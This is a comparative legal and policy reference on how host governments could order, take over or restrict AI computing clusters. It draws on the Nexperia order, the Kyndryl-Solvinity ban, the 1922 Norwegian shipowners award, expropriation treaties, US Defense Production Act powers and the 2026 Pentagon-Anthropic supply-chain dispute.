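In early 2026 the federal government published a national interest framework for data centers and AI infrastructure. Constance (2026), in *New National Interest Framework For Data Centres And AI Infrastructure In Australia*, describes the framework's five expectations of developers, which are to serve Australia's national interest, support the move to cleaner energy, use water responsibly, invest in local skills and jobs, and strengthen Australian research and technology. Under the energy expectation, which is the most concrete, developers should back new renewable power, pay for their own grid connections and help reduce demand when electricity supply is short.

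The framework is best read as guidance. Constance calls it a "useful guide" and expects projects with a clear public benefit to get priority, but also writes that developers "must address" the five areas to win approval. Even if an expectation has no legal force of its own, the Treasurer could make it binding as a condition of investment approval.

The expectation about local technology could be the hardest for an American owner to meet. According to Constance, operators must ensure that Australia's digital capability can be "independently controlled from within Australia." If officials applied that to each large cluster, the owner might need local staff who could keep it running without headquarters. Those staff would make the site more useful to Australia in a dispute with the United States and make it easier for an Australian government to run the cluster against its owner's wishes.

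## The Netherlands: the Nexperia order and the screening of foreign buyers

In September 2025 a Dutch minister used a 1952 supply law to stop Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, from moving its assets without permission. Eight months later the government stopped the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which hosts the login service for Dutch government websites. Neither Nexperia nor Solvinity ran an AI cluster, but the government was willing to stretch that law to cover a modern technology company and to block a buyer from an allied country.

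### Why the minister intervened at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Dutch company NXP sold it to Chinese investors in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in December 2019, according to the official timeline in *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (2025) by Vincent Karremans, then minister of economic affairs. Other governments already distrusted Nexperia's ownership. Britain had forced it to sell a chip factory in Newport, and Germany had excluded it from subsidies. In late 2023 Nexperia itself approached the Dutch ministry to discuss safeguards.

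On 18 September 2025 the ministry received reports that Nexperia was improperly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company outside the group. Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, controlled that company and owned most of it. The reports also described advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites once enough of these assets had moved. Karremans decided in principle to intervene on 25 September and issued the order on 30 September.

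Investment screening was no help because nobody was buying Nexperia. Minister Karremans' *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris* (2025), a set of written answers to members of parliament, calls the 1952 law the only suitable and proportionate tool among those the government considered.

### What the 1952 law allows

The Goods Availability Act lets any Dutch minister give a binding order to whoever owns, holds or uses goods. The minister must judge the order necessary to keep the goods available in preparation for an emergency. The Act applies regardless of the owner's nationality.

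The original text, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), defines goods as all things, "movable" or not, tangible or intangible. An order could forbid the holder to change, move or use up the goods, or to change how they are used. It could also require the holder to make specific changes, maintain the goods, or act outside the Netherlands. Parliament has since reworded the section on orders, but its basic purpose is the same.

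Karremans told parliament that a serious threat to Dutch economic security can count as an emergency, and that the government only has to be able to imagine an emergency, not identify a specific one. This is a very broad reading of a law that parliament passed with war in mind.

Under the 1952 text, if a company disobeys an order, the minister can have others carry it out with the company's equipment and at its expense, and the company's staff must help. This is close to a takeover power, but it covers only what the order requires. Deliberate disobedience could bring up to two years in prison. The state must compensate holders for losses the order causes, and a commission sets the amount if they can't agree. Anyone affected can lodge an objection to the order.

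### What the order blocked

The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's interests or its future in Europe, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). It could last at most a year. Wingtech said it covered Nexperia and 30 entities worldwide and prohibited changes to their assets, intellectual property, operations and staff (Yicai Global, *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech's Control of Dutch Unit*).

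Ordinary production could continue. In a letter to parliament on 19 November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans described the state as a supervisor and rejected reports that it had taken control of the company. That is a fair description of the order itself, since the state acquired no shares, ran no factories, and didn't move officials in as Britain did at British Steel.

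Many of the assets Karremans wanted to protect were outside the Netherlands. As Karremans (2025) explained in *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj*, the order reached them through the Dutch head office, which controlled the subsidiaries. The order therefore depended heavily on the cooperation of Nexperia's board, which still included Zhang Xuezheng.

The government hadn't planned to announce the order, but it became public on 12 October, 12 days after it was issued, because others had disclosed it. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, this was the first time the government had used the Act.

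### The separate court case

The day after the order, three senior Nexperia executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam that handles company disputes, to investigate how the company was run. The court provisionally suspended Zhang Xuezheng almost immediately. After a hearing, it kept the suspension in place, appointed a director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The shareholder kept one share so that it could still attend meetings and receive information.

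| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The minister | Three Nexperia executives |
| Legal basis | Goods Availability Act | Company law |
| Whose interest it protects | The public's | The company's |
| Main effect | The minister can block transfers of assets and knowledge | The chief executive and shareholder lose control |
| Status in December 2026 | Suspended in November 2025, and its one-year limit has passed | Still in force |

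The court found reasons to doubt that Nexperia was being managed properly, including conflicts of interest and risks to its finances. On 11 February 2026 it ordered a full investigation and upheld the suspension, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia* (2026). The court states on the judiciary's website, Rechtspraak, that the minister's order "plays no role in this decision."

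The order and the court case still reinforced each other. The state joined the case and supported the executives' requests, partly because suspending the chief executive would make the board more likely to cooperate with the order. One of the court's concerns was that Nexperia hadn't kept certain commitments to the Dutch government. Wingtech therefore had some reason to see the order and the case as one campaign, even though the minister couldn't tell the judges what to decide.

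### China's export ban

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

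On 4 October 2025, four days after the Dutch order, China required export licenses for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers faced long waits and chip shortages. Production lines in the European car industry stopped for several weeks, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Wingtech wanted any deal to restart exports to include the chief executive's return, Bloomberg Government reported in *Nexperia's Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025).

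Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. China had begun to approve exports, which he called "a show of goodwill" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). He told parliament that the court's measures remained in place and that Nexperia no longer showed signs of the behavior that had worried him. Nexperia still had to tell the ministry about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites. In December Karremans wrote that the government was keeping the order in reserve.

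A member of parliament asked how an order meant to protect the supply of chips could be proportionate if it had disrupted that supply. Karremans replied that without the order, Europe would have lost its last capacity to make this type of chip and become completely dependent on other countries. That may be right, but it's hard to check because the government has kept its legal advice and much of its evidence confidential. The case does show that a host state can have a strong legal position and still be very exposed to retaliation.

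### The dispute in late 2026

The dispute over control of Nexperia continues without an active ministerial order. The suspended order's one-year limit passed at the end of September 2026, so it has probably lapsed unless the suspension paused the time limit. A minister could issue a new order.

Meanwhile, the Chinese business has become less dependent on Europe. It began mass production with larger, 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after its supply of European wafers stopped, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang Jie, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

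Wingtech and Nexperia are also suing each other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch measures, according to Zhang Jie (2026), *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*. Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China, according to Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. Wingtech rejects that claim and is also seeking up to $8 billion from the Dutch state through treaty arbitration, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

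On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber imposed new restrictions on Wingtech and ordered it to withdraw certain claims in China. Penalties for disobeying could reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials now plan to find out whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). This does not mean a sale is close, but Wingtech has already been without control of Nexperia for more than a year.

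### Could a minister use the Act on an AI cluster?

The Goods Availability Act could cover most of what an AI company keeps in a Dutch data center. Buildings and chips are goods. Model weights probably are too, because the 1952 definition includes intangible things and Karremans treated know-how and intellectual property as assets he could protect. If an American owner were about to withdraw, a minister could order it to leave the chips in place and not wipe the servers. The minister could do this secretly, before the owner had time to react.

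The Act would be a poor basis for stopping a dangerous training run, because its purpose is to keep goods available. It would fit better if Dutch hospitals or banks depended on the cluster. Even then, the Netherlands would have the same problem as Britain or Norway if the owner locked the software from abroad.

Nexperia was also an unusually convenient target because its head office was in the Netherlands, and the minister could affect factories in other countries by giving orders to that office. An American cloud company, by contrast, runs its Dutch subsidiary from headquarters in the United States, so an order to the subsidiary would have little effect outside the Netherlands.

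The United States could retaliate at least as effectively as China did. It could restrict exports of AI chips, or tell American companies to withhold software and cloud services that Dutch businesses use every day. A Dutch minister would have to consider that before intervening in an American-owned data center.

China's retaliation worked only partly. The minister suspended the order, but Wingtech didn't get its chief executive back, because a court had removed him and ministers can't offer to withdraw a judge's ruling in a negotiation. An American owner could face the same problem if managers at its Dutch subsidiary took it to court, although the court would need evidence of mismanagement, not just a political dispute.

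### Which data center purchases need notice

Dutch investment screening is a separate system. Its most important law for data centers is the Telecommunications Sector (Undesirable Control) Act, in force since 1 October 2020. A buyer must notify the government before gaining control of a telecommunications company if that control would bring significant influence over the sector. Control includes holding more than 30 percent of the votes, according to an official explanation of the bill in Staatscourant (2019), the government gazette.

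The bill's definition of a telecommunications company includes hosting services and data centers, but not data centers that are only or mainly for the owner's own use (Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site). The bill would therefore not cover a cluster that an AI company owns and uses to train its own models. If the company bought a commercial data center to convert into such a cluster, it might still have to give notice, because the site would be serving other customers when it was bought.

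The size threshold for data centers is 50 megawatts. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, describes this as installed capacity, but the official decree in Staatsblad (2020) refers to a data center's annual consumption. The difference could matter for a new cluster that has a 60-megawatt connection but hasn't installed most of its chips. Yicai also reports that Dutch and other EU buyers get no exemption.

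The decree also has a formula for companies that provide several kinds of service. It divides data center consumption in megawatts by 50, divides the number of internet or telephone customers by 100,000, and treats other services similarly. Presumably the company passes the threshold if the results add up to more than one. An operator with 30 megawatts of data centers and 50,000 internet customers would score 0.6 plus 0.5, or 1.1, so its buyer would have to give notice even though neither business is large enough on its own.

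The minister can prohibit a buyer from acquiring control if that would threaten the public interest. The minister can also prohibit an owner from continuing to hold control, according to the explanatory note in the Raad van State's *Besluit ongewenste zeggenschap telecommunicatie*. The power could therefore, in principle, force out an existing owner.

According to Yicai, the Netherlands has had a national halt on new hyperscale data centers above 70 megawatts since 2022. An American company that wants a large Dutch cluster may therefore have more reason to buy an existing site, which makes the screening rules more relevant.

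### The American buyer the government turned away

The government first used this law to block a purchase in May 2026, when it stopped Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Dutch Government Blocks Kyndryl's Acquisition of Solvinity in First-Ever Telecom FDI Prohibition* (2026). Kyndryl, a technology services company that used to be part of IBM, had announced the deal on 7 November 2025. Solvinity provides the infrastructure for DigiD, which millions of people use to log in to Dutch public services, and for MijnOverheid, a government services portal.

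Members of parliament worried that US authorities could use American law to demand Dutch citizens' data and that the United States could block access to DigiD, according to Techzine's *Regulator investigates Kyndryl's acquisition of Dutch Solvinity*. Parliament recommended moving DigiD away from Solvinity before the takeover. A journalist and the privacy group Privacy First went to court over the deal, according to *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

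The competition authority, ACM, cleared Kyndryl's purchase of Solvinity in February 2026 because the concerns about it were unrelated to competition. It left national security to the Investment Screening Bureau, part of the economic affairs ministry. The bureau had received notice of the purchase on 21 November 2025 and recommended a complete ban. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, accepted the recommendation on 25 May 2026. She described the review as country-neutral, risk-based and proportionate, according to Techzine's *The Netherlands blocks Kyndryl's acquisition of Solvinity*.

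Kyndryl's *Media statement* (2026) blamed the "politicization of this process." There was certainly political pressure, but the bureau's recommendation suggests that officials also saw a security problem that conditions couldn't fix. The ministry won't discuss the details, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

Kyndryl, the American buyer, didn't challenge the ban and has dropped the deal. Solvinity's side objected, and Aerdts had to make a new decision by the end of September 2026, according to Techzine's *Kyndryl abandons Solvinity acquisition, but case not yet closed*. Even a successful objection wouldn't revive the deal unless Kyndryl changed its mind.

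The objections would apply to any buyer that has to obey American law, and they didn't depend on anything Kyndryl had done. The same argument could apply to a data center operator whose customers include Dutch ministries or hospitals.

The reasoning behind the ban on Kyndryl buying Solvinity applies much less to a cluster that trains AI models. Such a site may hold very little Dutch personal data, and Dutch citizens wouldn't lose access to public services if it stopped running. A buyer could also reduce the risk by leaving a target's government hosting business out of the deal. One refusal in almost six years doesn't suggest that the Netherlands wants to keep American companies out. Kyndryl still runs important systems for other Dutch customers, and the ban didn't affect that work.

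## What a host state owes an owner whose property it takes

The Chinese owners of British Steel and Nexperia have both turned to investment treaties, which are agreements between governments on how each will treat the other's investors. An American company that lost an AI cluster in Britain or the Netherlands couldn't do the same, because the United States has no treaty with either country that lets a company bring its own claim. The company would still have some protection under general international law, which limits what a state can do with foreigners' property. In a leading case on those limits, from 1922, the United States was the host state and the owners were Norwegian.

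### The ships the United States took in 1917

From July 1915, Norwegians signed contracts with American shipyards for new ships and paid in installments. On 3 August 1917, four months after entering the First World War, the US government requisitioned almost every large merchant ship under construction in the country. The order covered 437 steel ships, according to the award in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Norwegian Shipowners' Claims* (1922). The yards had to finish the ships for the Emergency Fleet Corporation, a government-owned company, and could not accept further payments from the original buyers.

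Norway sent the explorer Fridtjof Nansen to negotiate. On 6 October the chairman of the US Shipping Board told him the US government would keep the ships. The buyers of the 15 ships in the case had already paid almost $2.5 million, and the government refunded none of it.

In December 1919 Norway claimed $15.6 million from the United States. More than six months later, its minister in Washington complained in *The Norwegian Minister (Bryn) to the Secretary of State* that he had received no reply and that the delay was causing great hardship. In June 1921 the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to three arbitrators, one American, one Norwegian and one Swiss.

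### Why the contracts counted as property

The United States argued that it had taken only hulls and materials. It said the Norwegians still had their contracts, that the war had made those contracts impossible to carry out, and that American law didn't compensate for such indirect losses. It offered $2.7 million. Norway argued that the United States had taken the contracts themselves, and it wanted about $18 million, including compound interest.

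The tribunal agreed with Norway about the contracts because the Fleet Corporation had taken the Norwegians' place as the buyer and kept the benefit of their money. It did so by telling the yards to keep building to the original specifications and paying them only the installments that the Norwegians still owed. The tribunal also found that contract rights were property under both American and Norwegian law.

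The arbitrators accepted that the United States could requisition the ships during the war. But they found no public need to keep the ships after 1 July 1919, just after the Treaty of Versailles, and held the United States liable for keeping them past that date. The United States owed compensation whether or not the original taking was lawful.

### How the tribunal valued unfinished ships

The tribunal set out to find the market value of each contract on 6 October 1917. It considered the price, the payments already made, the promised delivery date, the yard's reputation and how much of the material had arrived. It deducted the installments the buyer would still have had to pay.

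Suppose a buyer had agreed to pay $1 million for a ship and had paid $300,000, leaving $700,000 owed. If the same unfinished ship, with the same delivery date, would have sold for $1.6 million once completed and paid for, the contract was worth about $900,000, three times what the buyer had spent. The tribunal published no formula, but its method implies roughly this calculation.

It refused to simply reimburse the claimants' expenses because some had bought their contracts at inflated prices, in a few cases after the requisition. It also gave little weight to speculative wartime prices or to prices that governments had held down.

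The tribunal awarded $11,995,000, including five years of simple interest, which was about four and a half times what the United States had offered. Three of the contracts were for ships whose keels the yard never laid. The United States had offered $22,260 for each of those contracts, and the tribunal awarded $205,000.

### Payment under protest

The American arbitrator refused to attend when the tribunal announced its decision. In a letter the State Department published as *The Secretary of State to President Harding*, Secretary of State Charles Hughes called the award "confused, poorly reasoned" but advised paying it. Refusing would have made it harder for the United States to insist that other countries obey arbitrators. Hughes also worried about an old treaty with Norway that barred each country from seizing the other's ships and goods for any public purpose. The two governments had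 agreed to keep the treaty out of the arbitration, but Norway could have raised it in a new one. The United States had relied on a similar clause against Spain.

The government paid about $12.24 million in February 1923. In a note sent with the money, it refused to accept the award as a precedent, according to the Auckland Star's *Commandeered Ships* (1923). It denied that a state requisitioning this kind of property owed neutral foreigners better treatment than its own citizens. It also complained that the tribunal hadn't explained how it calculated the damages, as The Press' *A Decision Questioned* (1923) reported. The Norwegian diplomat Daniel Steen replied in *The Norwegian Chargé (Steen) to the Secretary of State* that the award was correct and that later tribunals would decide whether it was a precedent.

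The American note could now be used against American companies. If Norway requisitioned chips from every large data center in the country, it could cite the United States' own view that foreign owners deserve no special treatment.

### What carries over to chips and reserved capacity

Chips and buildings are clearly physical property, and a state that takes them permanently owes compensation. A customer's reserved computing capacity is closer to the Norwegian contracts. If the Norwegian government used the chips that Microsoft rents at Narvik and paid Nscale, the site's owner, under the terms of Microsoft's contract, it would be doing almost exactly what the Fleet Corporation did.

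Microsoft's claim would be much weaker if Norway only cut the power. Nobody would have taken over Microsoft's contract, so Norway could argue that the loss was indirect, as the United States did before the 1922 tribunal. The tribunal expressly avoided deciding whether international law requires compensation for indirect losses. Under some of the shipbuilding contracts, each payment also gave the buyer part-ownership of the ship, whereas a cloud customer normally doesn't own any particular chip.

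The valuation method would benefit a company that had reserved capacity cheaply before a shortage, because it uses the contract's value on the day of the taking. It would probably not cover profits from a model the company hadn't finished training. The tribunal compensated owners for what they could have sold in 1917, and a partly trained model has no obvious market price.

Rules on compensation for taken property fit copied model weights very poorly. When a government copies the weights, the owner keeps the original but loses secrecy and perhaps a competitive lead.

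### The modern rule

Under the modern rule, a state may expropriate foreign property only for a public purpose, without discrimination, and with compensation. Treaties usually require a fair legal procedure as well.

The clearest kind of taking is direct expropriation, which *Annex 14B* (2022) of Britain's trade agreement with New Zealand defines as a formal transfer of title or "outright seizure." Many treaties also cover indirect expropriation, where the owner keeps the title but a government measure has much the same effect as a seizure. To decide whether this has happened, tribunals typically consider how much value the owner lost and for how long, the purpose of the measure, and whether the government had given the owner specific assurances.

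A state normally owes no compensation for even-handed regulation that serves safety or another public purpose, even if it is expensive for the owner. A week-long shutdown to remove hackers would almost certainly count as regulation. An order that kept a cluster switched off until its chips were obsolete might count as expropriation, especially if ministers had promised the owner stable conditions for operating it. Outcomes for cases between these two are hard to predict.

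Many treaties also have an exception for essential security, and its wording affects who decides whether a measure was necessary. The United States' 1953 treaty with Japan allows measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests." The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has interpreted similar wording in American treaties with Nicaragua and Iran, and both times decided for itself whether the measures were necessary. Newer agreements, including the American ones with Canada and Australia, allow whatever measures a government "considers necessary," which leaves much less for a court to review.

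It is also unclear whether the exception removes the duty to pay. The closest case to reserved computing capacity may be that of Devas, an Indian company that leased satellite capacity from a state-owned firm. India cancelled the lease in 2011, partly to keep the radio spectrum for its armed forces. In 2016 a tribunal ruled that the security exception covered the 60 percent of the spectrum set aside for military and similar uses, but that India had expropriated the rest. If a host state seized a cluster and gave half the chips to its army and half to its universities, it might have to pay only for the universities' half.

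### What protects an American owner in each country

| Host state | Treaty promise to American owners | Who can bring an international claim |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No investment treaty with the United States | The owner, at the European Court of Human Rights |
| Canada | Investment chapter of the North American trade agreement | The US government |
| Norway | 1928 treaty requiring just compensation | The owner, at the European Court of Human Rights; the US government, if Norway agrees to a forum |
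| Japan | 1953 treaty requiring prompt and full compensation | The US government, at the ICJ |
| Australia | 2005 free trade agreement covering expropriation | The US government |
| Netherlands | 1956 treaty requiring prompt and just compensation | The owner, at the European Court of Human Rights; the US government, at the ICJ |

In all six countries, the owner can also use the national courts, though what it can win there depends on national law.

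**Japan.** The U.S. treaty with Japan, in the United Nations' *Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation* (1955), is unusually useful to an American data center owner. Japan must pay the "full equivalent" of any property it takes and arrange payment by the time of the taking. A protocol extends this to property that Americans hold indirectly, so it covers a cluster that an American company owns through a Japanese subsidiary. If Japan places private businesses under public control, it must treat American-owned ones no worse than Japanese ones. But the treaty gives the company no right to sue, and either government can end it with a year's notice.

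**Canada.** American companies in Canada have lost the right they had under the North American Free Trade Agreement to take Canada to arbitration themselves. Its replacement, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), took effect in July 2020 and allows investors' claims only under three annexes, according to the treaty text from the International Trade Administration (2023). Two of these cover only disputes between Mexico and the United States. The third preserved claims over older investments but expired on 1 July 2023, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The 2026 USMCA Review*. An American owner would now have to persuade Washington to bring a case against Canada.

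The agreement's future is also uncertain. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend it for another 16 years. It doesn't expire until 2036, but any member can leave with six months' notice, and the agreement has no general clause protecting existing investments after a withdrawal. Trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. The US trade representative has since said a deal is close (Global News, *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*, 2026). Canada was still pressing for renewal in mid-November (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026).

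Britain, Norway and the Netherlands are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the property of companies as well as people, whatever their nationality. A company usually has to go through the national courts before it can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which gives governments considerable freedom over how much to pay. After Britain nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977, former shareholders complained that the compensation was far too low, but the court ruled for Britain in 1986. A foreign owner may have a somewhat stronger case, because the convention also requires respect for the general principles of international law.

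**Australia.** The US free trade agreement with Australia requires compensation for expropriation but leaves disputes to the two governments. An American company might get around this, in Australia or elsewhere, by owning its cluster through a subsidiary in a country with a stronger treaty. It would have to set up that ownership before a dispute was foreseeable. In 2015, a tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's challenge to Australia's law on plain cigarette packaging because the tobacco company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company too late.

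Where only the US government can bring a claim, the owner also depends on American foreign policy. The government might drop a strong claim to protect a military base or a trade deal, or pursue a weak one because the cluster matters to national security.

### Money arrives too late to restore a training run

The Norwegian owners waited more than five years for their money, and some later cases have taken much longer. In April 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned an electronics factory owned by the American company Raytheon, which was preparing to close it. The United States didn't take Italy to the ICJ until 1987, and the court ruled against the United States in 1989. The judges weren't convinced that the requisition had caused Raytheon's loss, because the business was already close to insolvency.

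An AI company could have a similar problem proving its loss. It would have to show that it would have finished its model on time without the government's intervention, but training runs fail or fall behind for many other reasons. If a competitor released a better model during the shutdown, the two sides could argue for years about whether the company would have kept its lead.

Even a full award wouldn't make up for the months the company lost. The shipowners could buy other ships after the war, when ships were easier to get. An AI developer that loses a cluster during a race to build a new model, or a government that loses one during a cyber attack, needs replacement chips immediately. A Wolters Kluwer blog suggests that investors consider political-risk insurance, which might pay sooner than a state would, but the money would help little if every comparable cluster were already in use.

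## The United States: powers over clusters at home and rules for clusters in allied countries

An American-owned AI cluster in Texas has the same host state and owner state, so its owner can't receive conflicting orders from two national governments. But the US government can require the company to serve the military before its other customers, restrict its dealings with foreigners and, in some circumstances, take its property. American export law also applies to advanced chips in allied countries, so a company that builds a cluster there is subject to both the host government and the US government.

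### Priority orders and allocation

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept an order that promotes national defense and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The act's definition of national defense includes energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have used an ever-wider definition to subsidize favored industries.

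Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act periodically. In June 2026, President Trump invoked it over munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. In October, the administration turned to it to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

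Suppose the Pentagon wants 10,000 chips for a year from a cloud company whose cluster is full. It could place a priority order under the Defense Production Act, and the company would have to displace other customers to fill it. The government would pay, usually on the supplier's normal terms, and the act would protect the company from damages claims by those customers. Deliberately refusing the order is punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine.

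A cluster that an AI company uses only for its own training is harder to reach this way. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally reject a priority order for a service it provides only to itself and hasn't sold in the past two years, unless the department directs otherwise. A supplier can also reject an order for a service it can't perform, but it is unclear whether that would protect a company that refused to retrain a model without its safeguards.

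The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which could mean reserving part of a cluster for government work. To use this power to control the general civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Allocation has been rare since the Cold War, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

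Only the act's information powers have clearly been used on AI clusters. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used them to require reports from the owners of the largest clusters and the developers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The limit on seizure

The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A separate law on military conscription still lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. It refers to "articles or materials," so a court might have to decide whether computing power qualifies as either.

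Without a law like that, a president can't simply seize a company's property. On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He feared a strike would cut off weapons for the troops in Korea. The companies' managers kept running the mills for the government, much as British Steel's managers did in 2025.

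The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had acted unlawfully. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power for labor disputes in 1947. The owners got their mills back after 55 days, which would be too long for a company in the middle of a training run but was much faster than the Canadian courts acted after the 2022 emergency.

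The steel case limits what presidents can do but doesn't limit Congress. Congress could pass a law to take over a particular cluster, as Parliament did for the Scunthorpe steelworks, though Congress seldom moves that fast. American courts, unlike British ones, could strike the law down, and the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for property the government takes.

Two wartime cases suggest that, as in Norway and Australia, an AI company would have a much weaker claim to compensation if the government switched off its chips than if it used them. The army took over a laundry in Nebraska during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court decided in 1949 that the owner could be paid for the customers it lost as well as for the use of the building. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The court decided in 1958 that the mines'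 owners were owed nothing, because the government had not taken the mines.

### Other ways to restrict a domestic cluster

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Possible effect on a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | President | Bars dealings with foreign investors, suppliers or customers |
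| Communications Act (1934) | War or the threat of war | President | Could close or take over its outside connections |
| Federal Power Act (1935) | War or an electricity emergency | Energy secretary | Redirects electricity between power companies |
| Texas grid law (2025) | A shortage severe enough for power cuts | State grid operator | Cuts power to new sites of 75 megawatts or more |

The 1977 act is the broadest of these, and presidents can keep an emergency in force for decades by renewing it every year. But the act only covers property in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest, so it gives the president little power over a cluster whose owners, lenders and customers are all American. It also lets the president confiscate property only if the United States is fighting a war or has been attacked, and then only foreign property.

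The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can also review foreign investments in American data center businesses, especially those with advanced computing or a lot of sensitive data, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026). An AI company that raises money in the Gulf to build a data center in Ohio could need the committee's approval.

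Local governments are a more common obstacle. Brookings reports that some counties have already halted data center construction and that several state legislatures are considering statewide bans, with support from both parties. These measures mostly threaten clusters that a company has yet to build rather than those it already runs.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government came into conflict with Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies, over limits on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026),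 a summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days on 24 February to accept such a term, but the company refused.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk." Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon also barred their use in defense work, including by its contractors.

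Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal judge in California called one version of the designation "illegal and baseless" and ruled that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, which had a different legal basis, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

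On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

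The case shows how much a government can do to a domestic company without emergency powers. Both designations rested on procurement law, which lets the government choose what it buys. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed about three weeks before the appeals court ruled, so even a win there would have come late.

This episode is weaker evidence about the security of clusters, because the Pentagon's orders didn't stop a training run, take any chips or make Anthropic hand over its model weights. The orders also didn't depend on where Anthropic's computers were, and Hegseth could have issued the same orders if all of them had been in Norway.

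Allied governments may find the appeals court's reasoning about Anthropic useful. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Dutch politicians had a similar worry about an American company running their country's public login system.

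### How Washington ranked allied soil in 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published what is usually called the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule put 18 foreign countries and territories in a top tier, where most companies could receive chips without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. All six countries whose laws this reference compares were in that tier.

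The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set two conditions for a country to be in the top tier. Its government had to have measures to keep advanced technology from being diverted to countries such as China. The country also needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use AI to advance the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. Neither condition concerned the host state's power to give orders to a data center, close it or take it over.

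The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls warned that chips or models could be stolen or diverted even from a trusted company in an ally with strong export controls. But it also concluded that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad for the United States to keep its lead in AI.

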